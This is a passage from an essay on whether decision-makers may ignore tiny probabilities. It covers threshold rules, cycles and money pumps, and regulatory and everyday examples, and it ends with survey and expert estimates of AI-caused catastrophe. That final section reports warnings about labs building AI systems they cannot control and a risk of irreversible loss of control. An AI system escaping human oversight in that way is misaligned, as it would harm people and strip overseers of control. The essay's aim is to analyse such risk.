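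On the outcome rule, a person ignores every outcome with a probability below *t*. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so she divides by their total:

value = Σ *p*(*o*) *v*(*o*) / Σ *p*(*o*), counting only outcomes *o* with *p*(*o*) ≥ *t*.

Each of the two large prizes has a probability of 0.6%, so she ignores both and values the ticket at 488 × $10 / 988, or $4.94.

Under the state rule, a person instead ignores improbable states of the world, which are ways things might turn out whatever she chooses, such as which ball the machine draws. She has to group the balls, since each one has only a 0.1% chance of being drawn. Kosonen suggests grouping balls that give the same payoffs under the options being compared. If the only alternative is not playing, the groups match the four possible results and the ticket is again worth $4.94.

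Under the tail rule, she orders the results from worst to best and ignores 1% of the probability at each end. That removes ten of the blanks, all six of the $1,001 prizes and four of the $1,000 prizes. The remaining 980 balls pay a total of $6,880, so the ticket is worth $7.02. Under a variation Tarsney describes, she rounds extreme results instead of removing them. She has less than a 1% chance of winning $1,001 but at least a 1% chance of winning $1,000 or more, so she counts $1,001 as $1,000 and values the ticket at $16.88.

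The table compares this ticket with a slightly simpler one on which all twelve large prizes are $1,000.

| Method | Six prizes of $1,000 and six of $1,001 | Twelve prizes of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | $16.89 | $16.88 |
| Outcome rule | $4.94 | $16.88 |
| State rule, if the alternative is not playing | $4.94 | $16.88 |
| Tail rule, removing the extremes | $7.02 | $7.02 |
| Tail rule, rounding the extremes | $16.88 | $16.88 |

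### Describing an outcome until it disappears

Under the outcome rule, adding a dollar to six of the prizes cuts the ticket's value by more than two-thirds. With twelve equal prizes, the chance of winning $1,000 is 1.2%, which is high enough to count. The extra dollar splits that into a 0.6% chance of $1,000 and a 0.6% chance of $1,001, both too low to count.

Describing an outcome in more detail lowers its probability. "The planter kills somebody" is more probable than "the planter kills somebody on a Tuesday", which is more probable than "the planter kills somebody on a Tuesday at four minutes past ten". With enough detail, every possible outcome falls below the threshold, including the good ones. In some gambles, every outcome is below the threshold even without added detail. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* mentions a payoff drawn at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1. Each exact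 number has a probability of zero, yet the gamble is clearly worth something.

Kosonen considers a natural repair that counts two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. Nobody cares whether the planter falls on a Tuesday, so that detail no longer matters. But people do prefer $1,001 to $1,000, so the ticket still loses most of its value. The person could also lower her threshold whenever it would exclude every outcome, but no threshold above zero is low enough for the random number. Tarsney mentions more sophisticated versions, such as ignoring the least probable outcomes until their probabilities add up to the threshold. On the first ticket, the two large prizes are equally improbable and together exceed 1%, so this version doesn't determine which one to ignore.

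The state rule has the same problem, and the grouping that solves it creates another. On the simpler ticket, the twelve winning balls form one group with a probability of 1.2%. If she is also offered a rival ticket that pays $1 for every even-numbered ball, and half the winning balls are even, that group splits into two groups of 0.6% each. She must ignore both, so the value of the first ticket falls from $16.88 to $4.94 even though the ticket itself has not changed.

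The tail rule works much better. It depends only on how good the results are and how much probability lies at each end, so splitting an outcome into several less likely ones makes no difference. In the gamble that pays a random number between 0 and 1, an agent using this rule would ignore results below 0.01 or above 0.99 and correctly value the gamble at one half.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no form of probability discounting is correct, including the tail rule. "Nicolausian discounting" is Monton's name for such discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.

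1. Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which we should ignore.
2. Anyone who ignores small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which of them to ignore.
3. Any precise procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value, or leads to cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
4. So probability discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or makes people's preferences incoherent.

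The random number is enough to establish the first premise, and the second follows from it. The third needs testing, and the tail rule illustrates its fanatical half. Suppose there is already a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone, and handing over your wallet would lower it by one in a billion. The tail rule ignores the worst 1% of results, but the war takes up the worst 10%, so nine percentage points remain in the calculation. The one-in-a-billion reduction remains too, so you have to hand over the wallet, just as you would if you maximized expected value. If the chance of war were only 0.5%, you could keep your money. Kosonen makes the same point about the mugger who promises happy days. Someone using the tail rule must pay him if they have a non-negligible chance of an equally good result for an unrelated reason, such as going to heaven.

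In Adler's terms, the tail rule puts a threshold on the simple probability of a disaster, whereas the mugger's victim wants to ignore a tiny incremental probability. The donor who can lower a one-in-a-hundred flood risk by one part in a billion is in the same position. Tarsney argues that nearly every realistic case is like this. A voter's candidate, for example, already has some ordinary chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises it very slightly.

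The remedy seems to be a threshold on the increment, so that a person ignores any small shift in probability wherever it occurs. The state rule comes close to this, because it ignores improbable states in which the person's choice would make a difference. But the state rule produces cycles, and Kosonen gives an example with balls numbered 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%.

| Option | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Balls 3 to 100 |
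|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares A with B, balls 1 and 2 give the same pair of payoffs, so they form one state with a probability of 2%, which counts. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so she prefers A. When she compares B with C, only ball 1 gives a different pair of payoffs from the rest. Its probability is 1%, so she ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When she compares C with A, balls 1 and 2 give different pairs of payoffs, so they form two states of 1% each. She ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. If she compares all three options in pairs, she will prefer another option to whichever one she picks. Lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this cycle, because replacing the $1,000 with a larger prize recreates it.

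A better rule might avoid that cycle, but Tarsney, who credits Cibinel with many of the same points, proves that no such rule can avoid cycles altogether. Suppose you always prefer a small sure gain, say $1, to moving 1% of the probability from a worse result to a better one, however far apart the two results are. You start with a certain $101, and there are again 100 balls.

- In the first trade, ball 1 drops to $1 and the other 99 balls rise to $102.
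- In the second, balls 1 and 2 pay $2 and the other 98 pay $103.
- The trades continue in this way, each adding $1 to 99 of the balls and taking $100 from the remaining one.
- After the hundredth trade, every ball pays $100.

You prefer each step to the one before, since you won't give up a near-certain dollar to protect a 1% chance of something much larger. But the steps take you from a certain $101 to a certain $100, and you surely prefer $101, so your preferences are cyclic. Besides the rule itself, the argument assumes only that preferences shouldn't be cyclic, that a better certain result is preferable to a worse one, and that any result could be a little better. Tarsney finds it hard to see how anyone could deny the last two.

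Someone who gives every gamble a single score, as under the outcome and tail rules, therefore cannot ignore small shifts in probability everywhere. Preferences based on numerical scores cannot form a cycle, so in some case she must prefer a tiny shift in probability to a sure gain.

With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, a cycle of preferences takes at least a quadrillion trades to complete, and nobody will ever make that many. Tarsney grants that this makes the problem less serious but still thinks that cyclic preferences are too serious a flaw to accept. Cibinel also considers letting the threshold vary with the context, and argues that this brings back either the fanaticism or the cycles. He concludes that unless somebody finds a general framework for discounting, we have to accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a theory of rational choice is possible at all.

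Tarsney himself suggests that a person may have no preference between some gambles, and acquire one only when she chooses. She could accept the first ninety-nine of the hundred trades, each time adopting a preference for what she took, and end up with a 99% chance of $99 and a 1% chance of $200. She would then have to refuse the last trade, because it would leave her worse off than when she began. On this view she may ignore small probabilities for quite a long time, but her earlier choices limit how long. The view permits her to disregard a small risk in a particular choice, but it does not show that the risk counts for nothing, so it gives little support to a duty that ends at a fixed probability.

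### Ignoring the abnormal instead

Martin Smith keeps the threshold but applies it to normic risk instead of probability. On his view, people may ignore an outcome if it would require enough special explanation, as a fatal toaster fire would.

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, states the rule formally. Every state *S* has an abnormality ab(*S*), which is zero, a positive whole number or infinity, and depends on the person's evidence. She ignores every state whose abnormality is above a threshold *t*. If φ is the claim that none of the ignored states occurs, the value of an action *A* is

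Σ Pr(*S* | φ) × *u*(*A*, *S*),

where *u*(*A*, *S*) is the value of taking the action in that state. Abnormality settles which states go into the calculation, and probability settles how much each one weighs. Smith also lets people use ordinary expected value if they prefer, so they may ignore abnormal possibilities but never have to.

Smith's measure handles the description problem well, because abnormalities don't add up as probabilities do. Suppose a house has a one-in-20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and the same chance of containing another, and the owner ignores probabilities below one in 15,000. She could ignore each type separately but not asbestos in general, which has a one-in-10,000 chance. On Smith's measure, finding one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so it doesn't matter whether she lists them together. In the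 lottery example, no ball would need more explanation than any other, so the buyer counts all 1,000 and values the ticket at $16.89. A stranger who could launch nuclear missiles and used that power to steal wallets would need a great deal of explanation, so the person threatened may ignore the threat and keep her wallet.

However, Smith's normic rule doesn't seem to solve Nicolaus Bernoulli's puzzle. A run of fifty tails from a fair coin presumably needs no more explanation than any other sequence of fifty flips, so the St Petersburg game would still have infinite value. The rule also lets someone ignore far-fetched stories, but she would still have to give up everything she owned for a one-in-a-googol chance of a vast prize in a genuine lottery.

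Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections to this rule. The first is that it can treat two actions as equal even when one is worse in some ignored state and better in none. Smith replies that a person could break such ties by ordinary expected value. That answers the objection as stated, but if the safer action costs a penny more, there is no tie to break, and the rule lets her take the risk to save the penny.

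The second objection is that we shouldn't ignore abnormal risks that are easy to deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are all departures from how a body normally works, and all have effective treatments. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence, and that a patient's symptoms can make a disease the more normal explanation. Lyme disease is a harder case because it may cause no symptoms at first. Smith imagines booking a trip abroad and wondering whether he might have it, with no rash, fever or known tick bite. He thinks he may ignore the possibility, and he seems right, but acting on it would mean giving up the trip. Skipping a free, painless, ten-second test would be much harder to defend, and the normic threshold doesn't account for this difference in burden.

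A related difficulty is that abnormal events can happen often. If a bus breaks down on one journey in five, each breakdown still has a special explanation, but a passenger who ignored breakdowns for that reason would miss many appointments. Smith could reply that the passenger's knowledge of the bus's record is part of her evidence and makes a breakdown less abnormal. But he also holds that average levels and other purely statistical evidence don't make a possibility abnormal, so he would need to explain why statistics can make one normal.

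Lundgren and Stefánsson's last objection is that the worst possibilities are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon, a radioactive gas, escapes from some building materials, usually in tiny amounts. A very high level would be more unusual and more dangerous. Smith replies that knowing the average level gives us no reason to call a high level abnormal. If somebody had tested the materials thoroughly and found nothing, a high level would need explaining, and then we might ignore that possibility.

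Smith accepts that his rule will sometimes let people ignore extremely severe possibilities, and thinks this is correct. He uses an example from Dylan Balfour, in which someone chooses between two shops. The road to the nearer and cheaper one passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of crashing into an envoy on the way to vital negotiations and indirectly causing a nuclear war. On an expected-value calculation, that possibility could outweigh the shorter distance and lower prices. Smith thinks it would be absurd to choose the other shop for that reason.

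It would be absurd for the driver to choose the farther shop to avoid a war, but perhaps because she can't tell which route is riskier, rather than because the war is abnormal. If the nearer shop saves $5, the calculation favours the farther one when the diplomatic route raises the probability of a war that kills everyone by more than about one in 22 quadrillion. No driver could estimate a difference that small, or even say which way it goes, since the crash might equally delay an envoy who would have wrecked the talks. If she has no reason to think one more likely than the other, the two possibilities cancel, as Ord and colleagues said of the dropped pencil, and ordinary expected value already favours the nearer shop. If she somehow had good evidence that her route raised the chance of such a war by one in a billion, she would be causing eight expected deaths to save $5. Smith's rule might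 still let her go, depending on how abnormal the crash and its consequences would be on that evidence, but it is much less obvious that she should.

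## What goes wrong when small probabilities are ignored

If the two shops were equally near and equally cheap, the driver would have no reason to take the riskier road past the diplomatic buildings. But if the extra risk is below her threshold and she ignores it, she has to regard the two trips as equally good.

Lundgren and Stefánsson put this objection in a table. Each column is a way things might turn out, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

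| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

B is never better than A, and in state 3 it is worse. A therefore statewise dominates B, and most decision theorists think that nobody should choose a dominated option. But if state 3 is improbable enough to fall below the threshold, ignoring it makes the rows for A and B identical.

To show that this can happen in a realistic case, they describe an analyst who must rank playground paints by health risk alone. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. State 3 is that such a child comes to the playground. If its probability is below the threshold, the analyst will rank the paints as equally safe, although the one without the chemical is plainly safer.

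Smith suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected value, which would pick the safer paint. But the analyst must then work out the small risk whenever two options tie, so the threshold saves her no effort in those cases. Smith replies that ties are unusual and that saving effort was never his main reason for having a threshold. He also argues that if it is legitimate to ignore state 3, it is legitimate to treat A and B as equivalent, and nothing more needs explaining. This is consistent, but it would be hard to say to the parents of a sick child when the safer paint was on the same shelf at the same price.

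Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that the objection works only against thresholds that remove a risk from consideration. If a threshold only ends a duty, the analyst can still recommend the safer paint. But such a threshold also implies that the committee may buy the riskier paint for no reason. Lord Reid's reasonable man would not do that, because he neglects a real risk only if he has a valid reason.

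### One playground or all of them

Suppose a playground paint has a one-in-10-million chance, at each playground where it is used, of giving some child cancer. A town council that ignores probabilities below one in a million can ignore this risk when choosing paint for one playground. A ministry using the same threshold to choose paint for 100,000 playgrounds can't ignore it, because it faces a 1% chance of at least one cancer.

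Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this kind of conflict into a general dilemma. They first argue that the threshold has to depend on how many people are exposed. A threshold of one in 10,000, which some writers have used, allows 0.01 expected deaths in a village of 100 people but 34,000 across the United States. In a world of 10²⁰ people, even a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, which Peterson thought nobody doubted was negligible, would kill about 100 million.

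Somebody then has to decide which people to count together. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible when no more than 10,000 people face it, and a new chemical exposes everyone in a country of 10 million to that risk. If the country is made up of 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each, the risk is negligible in every town. Yet about ten people in the whole country can be expected to die, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000.

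If regulators apply the threshold locally, they treat a nearly certain death as negligible. If they apply it globally, they have to consider everyone the chemical will ever reach, along with the other chemicals they expect to approve. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that no ordinary decision-maker could do this, and perhaps not even a perfectly rational one, since the future may not be settled yet. If regulators could choose either approach, they would get contradictory answers about the same chemical.

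Finkel and Johnson, who surveyed the public about negligible risks, reply that a de minimis risk exposes everyone to a probability of harm but makes harm certain for no one. That is a good answer to an individual townsperson, and a contractualist like Frick might need no other, but it is a poor answer to a health minister because their own figure for a negligible risk, one in 770,000, amounts to about 440 deaths if everyone in the United States runs it.

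They also object that the world has about eight billion people, not 10²⁰. With that population, a one-in-a-trillion risk to everybody means 0.008 expected deaths, so Peterson's figure holds up, at least for one hazard at a time. But a threshold that low would have little use. Even the dye Orange No. 17, whose cancer risk is at most one in 19 billion, might exceed it by a factor of about fifty.

Aven and Seif (2022) defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They observed that the debate had mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and also considered accounts based on uncertainty. On such an account, people might ignore a risk only if its probability is low and the evidence for that estimate is strong. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied by clarifying their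 argument that both the local and the global approach have problems.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's original article had already considered whether the threshold should depend on the strength of the evidence. Someone might know that one coin is fair, and know only that another has either two heads or two tails. As far as she can tell, each has a 50% chance of landing heads, but she can be far more confident in the first estimate. Perhaps she should use a lower threshold, or none, when her confidence is low. They reply that their objection applies at every level of confidence that has a threshold.

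Requiring strong evidence helps with catastrophes that scientists know only from a calculation, because it rules out one-in-a-billion estimates based on shaky arguments. But it doesn't help when ten million people each run a one-in-a-million risk, because strong evidence of that risk is also strong evidence that about ten of them will die.

### Paying to undo a choice

Someone who ignores small probabilities can also prefer each trade in a series that leaves her worse off whatever happens. Such a series is called a money pump. Kosonen argues that one kind, the Independence money pump, is a difficult challenge for people who ignore small probabilities.

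Its name comes from the Independence axiom of decision theory. If you prefer one prospect to another, the axiom requires you to prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, as long as you get the same thing otherwise. Discounters break this rule because halving a probability can push it below the threshold.

Suppose a person ignores chances below 1%, the threshold used earlier, and can have either $5 or a ticket with a 1.8% chance of winning $1,000. She values the ticket at $18 on the outcome rule, or about $8 on the tail rule, so she prefers it. Now suppose she will receive her choice only if a coin lands heads. Her chance of winning $1,000 falls to 0.9%, which she ignores, so the ticket is worth nothing to her. A 50% chance of $5 is worth $2.50, so she now prefers the $5.

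1. She starts with the ticket, which is valid only if the coin lands heads.
2. Before the flip, a trader offers to replace it with $5 if the coin lands heads, for a fee of $1. She accepts.
3. The coin lands heads. The trader offers the ticket back in return for the $5 and another $1. She now values the ticket at $8 or more, so she accepts.
4. If the coin had landed tails, she would have had nothing and would still have paid the first dollar.

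She ends up with what she had at the start, a valid ticket after heads and nothing after tails, but she is $2 poorer in one case and $1 in the other.

A careful person would foresee the third step and refuse the second. The trader can get around this by starting her off with a right to the $5 if the coin lands heads, and telling her that after heads he will offer to swap it for the ticket. She knows she would accept, so doing nothing amounts to holding a ticket that she gets only if the coin lands heads, which she considers worthless before the flip. For $1, the trader will promise not to make the offer. She pays, although she could have kept the $5 for free by refusing the ticket later.

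Kosonen examines several ways discounters could avoid this loss. A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, so she would refuse the trader's offer after the flip. A self-regulating chooser avoids paying for anything she could have kept for free, so she would refuse to buy the promise. Either policy saves the dollar but makes her act against what she prefers at the time. The resolute chooser turns down a ticket she would rather have than $5, and the self-regulating one turns down a promise she considers a bargain.

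How much this problem matters depends on the threshold. It probably doesn't affect Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, because nobody sells tickets with odds just above that. But raffles with odds near Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 are common.

A threshold on duties can also give people a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose half of all brackets of the homeowner's make have a hidden flaw, which gives the planter a 1.8-in-a-million chance of falling and killing somebody, and the other half are safe. Until she looks, the chance is 0.9 in a million. With a threshold of one in a million, she has no duty to repair the bracket and, it seems, no duty to look. If she looks and finds the flaw, she has a duty to spend an hour on the ladder repairing it. Weighing costs against risks favors looking. Repairing a flawed bracket is worth about $25 and costs her $20 of time, a net gain of nearly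 $5. Since there is an even chance that her bracket is flawed, looking is worth about $2.30, more than the cost of the five minutes it takes.

### Forty thousand car trips

Smith ignores the chance of a fatal accident when he considers driving to the shops for an ingredient. That chance is just as small when he decides whether to wear a seat belt on the drive, but wearing one is much less of a burden than giving up the trip.

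In 1978, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein estimated that a person's chance of dying on an American car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Someone might make 40,000 trips over 50 years, which would give her a little over a 1% chance of dying in a crash and about a one-in-three chance of at least one disabling injury. They found that people shown the lifetime figures were more inclined to wear a seat belt than people shown the figures for a single trip.

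A driver who ignores any risk below one in a million can ignore the risk of death on each car trip, and so never wear a seat belt. But if she decides once, at 18, whether to wear a belt on all those same trips, the combined risk is ten thousand times the threshold and she must take it seriously.

Expected value gives the same answer for one trip as for a lifetime of trips. Suppose a seat belt halves the chance of death and takes five seconds to fasten. On one trip, it is worth about $2 and costs about three cents of the wearer's time. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, it is worth about $78,000 and costs about $1,100. The benefit is around seventy times the cost in each case, because both grow in proportion to the number of trips. If the belt took ten minutes to fasten, the cost would exceed the benefit in both cases.

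Defenders of thresholds can reply that a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt should apply the threshold to her policy rather than to each trip. This works for seat belts because the trips form an obvious group. It is less clear how to group the risks of a person who drives, cycles, takes medicines and lives near a chemical plant. Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma arises here too, because her lifetime risks add up to far more than any threshold, but each falls below it if she divides them finely enough.

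A driver who has survived 39,999 trips still faces only a one-in-3.5-million chance of dying on the next, as the defender could point out, because past trips are no longer a danger. This is a good reason for her not to worry more as the years go by, but it is no reason to leave the belt off.

### Reactors and elections

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit included ignoring an act's effects because they are very improbable among what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that caused a catastrophe, and the engineers would ignore all of these chances. If there were 100 reactors with 100 such components each, they would run this risk 10,000 times a day and have a catastrophe about every 100 days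 on average.

No engineer's decision about a single component would create a risk above the threshold. A defender could reply that the threshold should apply to whole reactors, as real safety goals do, or to the whole industry. But the engineer designing one valve then needs to know how much of the permitted risk the valve may account for, and she has to weigh improving the valve against improving other parts, so she can no longer use the threshold to decide which risks to ignore.

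Parfit thought that small chances also matter when an act could affect very many people, such as voting. He cited estimates that a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. For a purely selfish voter, that chance is worth far less than a cent. But suppose the better candidate would make the country's 340 million people better off by an average of $20 each, or $6.8 billion in total. The expected benefit of the vote is then $68, more than the $20 cost of an hour spent voting.

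The voter also has to be right about which candidate is better. If she is only 60% sure, there is a 40% chance that her vote pushes the wrong way, and its expected value falls to $13.60. She might then reasonably stay at home, as she might if the result were not in doubt, because in both cases her vote can be expected to do less good. By contrast, a threshold of one in a million would excuse her even if she were certain that the other candidate would start a war.

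As Tarsney argued, a single voter makes a small change to a substantial probability, so a de minimis threshold could excuse her only if it applied to the size of the change. Such a threshold would also excuse every other voter in all but the smallest elections.

### The twenty-fifth chicken

Consumers often say that what they buy makes no difference, because no farm will change its plans over one chicken. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan answered that a purchase carries its expected share of the effect. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands should therefore expect her purchase to cause

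1/25 × 25 = 1

extra chicken. The answer stays at one if the supplier works in batches of a million, because the chance of triggering an order falls as fast as the order grows. A customer with a threshold of one in 100,000 could ignore her purchase altogether in that case, although a million customers like her would certainly cause farmers to raise a million more birds.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that the expected effect of one purchase need not match the average effect, because real supply chains contain waste and slack. Suppose the butcher orders five crates a week, throws away whatever he doesn't sell, and changes his order only if sales rise above 125 or fall below 100. If he always sells between 108 and 116, one more sale has almost no chance of changing the order, so its expected effect is close to zero. Averaging the whole industry's harm over all its customers would greatly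 overstate that effect.

A defender of Kagan can answer that orders do change over the years, and by whole crates. A customer who knows nothing about the butcher's sales can't assume that they are safely in the middle of his range. Budolfson's argument is therefore strongest for customers who know a lot about the slack. Economists would have to determine how much slack a given market has.

This dispute does little to support thresholds, because neither side sets small probabilities to zero. Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how likely a purchase is to trigger a change, and hence about its expected effect, which is the probability of a change multiplied by its size. If Budolfson is right about the butcher, the purchase doesn't matter because its expected effect is tiny. He could accept that a one-in-a-million chance of changing a million birds' lives counts fully if the evidence supports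 it.

### Living without any threshold

Anyone persuaded by these objections still has to respond to the case of the devil who repeatedly offers longer life at slightly worse odds. Generalizing from this case, Beckstead and Thomas conclude in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory for ranking risky prospects must be reckless, be timid, or allow a series of improvements to end in something no better than the starting point. A reckless theory is fanatical. A timid theory refuses, at some point, to give up even a very small amount of probability for a larger prize, however large.

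The tail rule and its relatives are timid in this sense. Critics who reject every threshold and also want consistent rankings are likely to end up reckless. For example, suppose a rescuer can either save a drowning child or press a button that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives. The button saves two lives in expectation, so a rescuer who must do the most expected good has to press it and let the child drown. She would have to do the same at one in a googol if the number of lives were large enough.

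This problem is less severe if only people now alive count. Nobody can save more than about eight billion of them, so a chance below one in eight billion of saving people never outweighs one certain death. The button is then a problem only for people who also count future lives. A limit on what morality can demand also helps a little. If morality never requires someone to give up more than $10,000, she need not give Pascal's mugger her house, but she could still have to give him her wallet.

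Another option is to set an upper limit on value, which counts as timid but involves no probability cut-off. Kosonen shows that if such theories also hold that the good of a population is the sum of the good of its members, they can recommend a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

To see how a ceiling can go against people's interests, suppose a million people can each have 40 more years of life, or a single coin flip can give all of them 100 more years or none. Each person's expected gain is 50 years from the flip and 40 from the safe option. If 50 million years of life is the most that can count, the safe option scores 40 million and the flip only 25 million. A planner using the ceiling would choose the safe option, although the flip offers each person ten more expected years. (Many people would prefer the safe 40 years anyway, but the planner would choose it even for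 people who didn't.)

Some demands that look fanatical also remain under a ceiling. Tarsney argues that someone who maximises expected value below a ceiling may still give up a sure gain for a very small change in the probability of an outcome that was already fairly likely.

So critics of thresholds have to accept at least one uncomfortable view: that the rescuer should press the button, that value has a limit, that preferences can be cyclical, or, as Tarsney holds, that some prospects can't be ranked until a person chooses. None of this justifies a cut-off at one in a million, because the paradox concerns enormous prizes, while that cut-off would excuse the homeowner from ten seconds' work to protect one pedestrian.

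### Shortcuts for limited minds

Adler thinks the best case for de minimis tests rests on human limitations. His ideal decision-maker assigns a probability and a value to every possible history of the universe and adds up the values, weighted by probability. No human brain could hold even one such history, so analysts have to simplify. Economists, for example, study income tax with models in which a person's well-being depends only on their spending and leisure.

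Ignoring small probabilities is one way to simplify. Infinitely many curves could relate a dose of a chemical to the chance of illness, and a careful analyst would give a very large number of them some probability above zero. She can't consider them all, so Adler suggests that she must leave out the least likely ones. Even people who believe in calculating expected value therefore need some threshold. Agencies also use thresholds for screening, where an official makes a quick estimate of one person's risk and orders a full study only if the estimate is high enough.

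Saving effort isn't enough to justify a shortcut, since an official could save even more by flipping a coin. Adler's other examples of bad shortcuts include a rule that ignored cancer risks below one in ten, which would be easy to apply but would miss most of what matters. A rule that ignores each unlikely outcome can also go badly wrong if those outcomes are likely together and worse than the ones it keeps. If an agency uses only the models that most experts favour, and the minority models all predict more harm, its estimate will be too low.

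To find out whether a shortcut is good enough, the official would have to compare the policy it leads to with the one a full analysis would support. But that requires the full analysis she wanted to avoid. An adviser with unlimited mental powers could tell her which shortcut to use, but no such adviser exists. Economists have a theory of when it is worth gathering more information, but Adler finds that it doesn't help, because she would have to repeat the full calculation for every possible result of gathering it. He therefore thinks nobody can yet tell which tests are justified.

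He also doubts the defence that a fixed line keeps biased officials honest. Checking whether a cancer risk exceeds one in a million is harder than checking whether a car exceeded 55 miles an hour, because it means reviewing a risk assessment, which experts often dispute. Tests stated in words, such as "reasonable certainty" of no harm, are even vaguer. For chemicals that don't cause cancer, the FDA typically takes the highest dose that did animals no observable harm and divides it by 100. Dividing by 200 would give more assurance, and no particular factor marks the point where a food becomes safe.

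Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that thresholds save effort. If officials must apply a threshold to everyone a chemical will ever affect, they need as much information as a full analysis would require.

Some shortcuts may be partly defensible, because an official can sometimes put a rough upper limit on what a full analysis could achieve. Suppose the analysis would cost $2 million. If a solvent exposes 1,000 workers to a risk of at most one in a million each, regulation could prevent at most 0.001 expected deaths, worth about $13,700, and she can skip the analysis. If the same risk falls on 340 million people, regulation could prevent expected deaths worth up to $4.7 billion, and she should pay for the analysis. This shortcut ignores small expected harms rather than small probabilities, so its probability cut-off falls as the number of possible victims rises. For an accident that would kill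 everyone alive, she could skip the $2 million analysis only if she was sure that the probability was below about one in 55 billion.

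## What reasonable care asks of AI developers

AI developers could rely on a de minimis threshold only if the chance of an AI catastrophe fell below it. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably severe and irreversible disaster, caused by AI systems. Forecasters' estimates of that chance vary enormously, but hardly any are as low as the thresholds regulators have used.

### What forecasters and developers estimate

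The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and members of the public, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Respondents considered two scenarios for 2030, one with slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

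| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A disaster of this size could leave most people alive, so the same experts would probably give lower probabilities for extinction. They thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

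In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. When asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median respondent gave 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Only 1,321 researchers answered that question, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that there were four versions and that the others produced similar medians.

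The answer depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question, though people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that most were not worried about extinction. However, someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still name misinformation or job losses as their main worry, so the two surveys are compatible.

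Some of the highest estimates come from people who build AI systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not control. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

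Among the lower estimates of extinction risk from AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists 0.38% from superforecasters and less than 0.01% attributed to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of the best-known sceptics of the risk. Even 0.01% is a hundred times the EPA's one-in-a-million threshold for air pollutants, and it amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths. Calling the risk de minimis therefore requires a probability far below 0.01%. LeCun's estimate may well be that low, since 0.01% is only its upper limit.

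### Whether the risk is far-fetched

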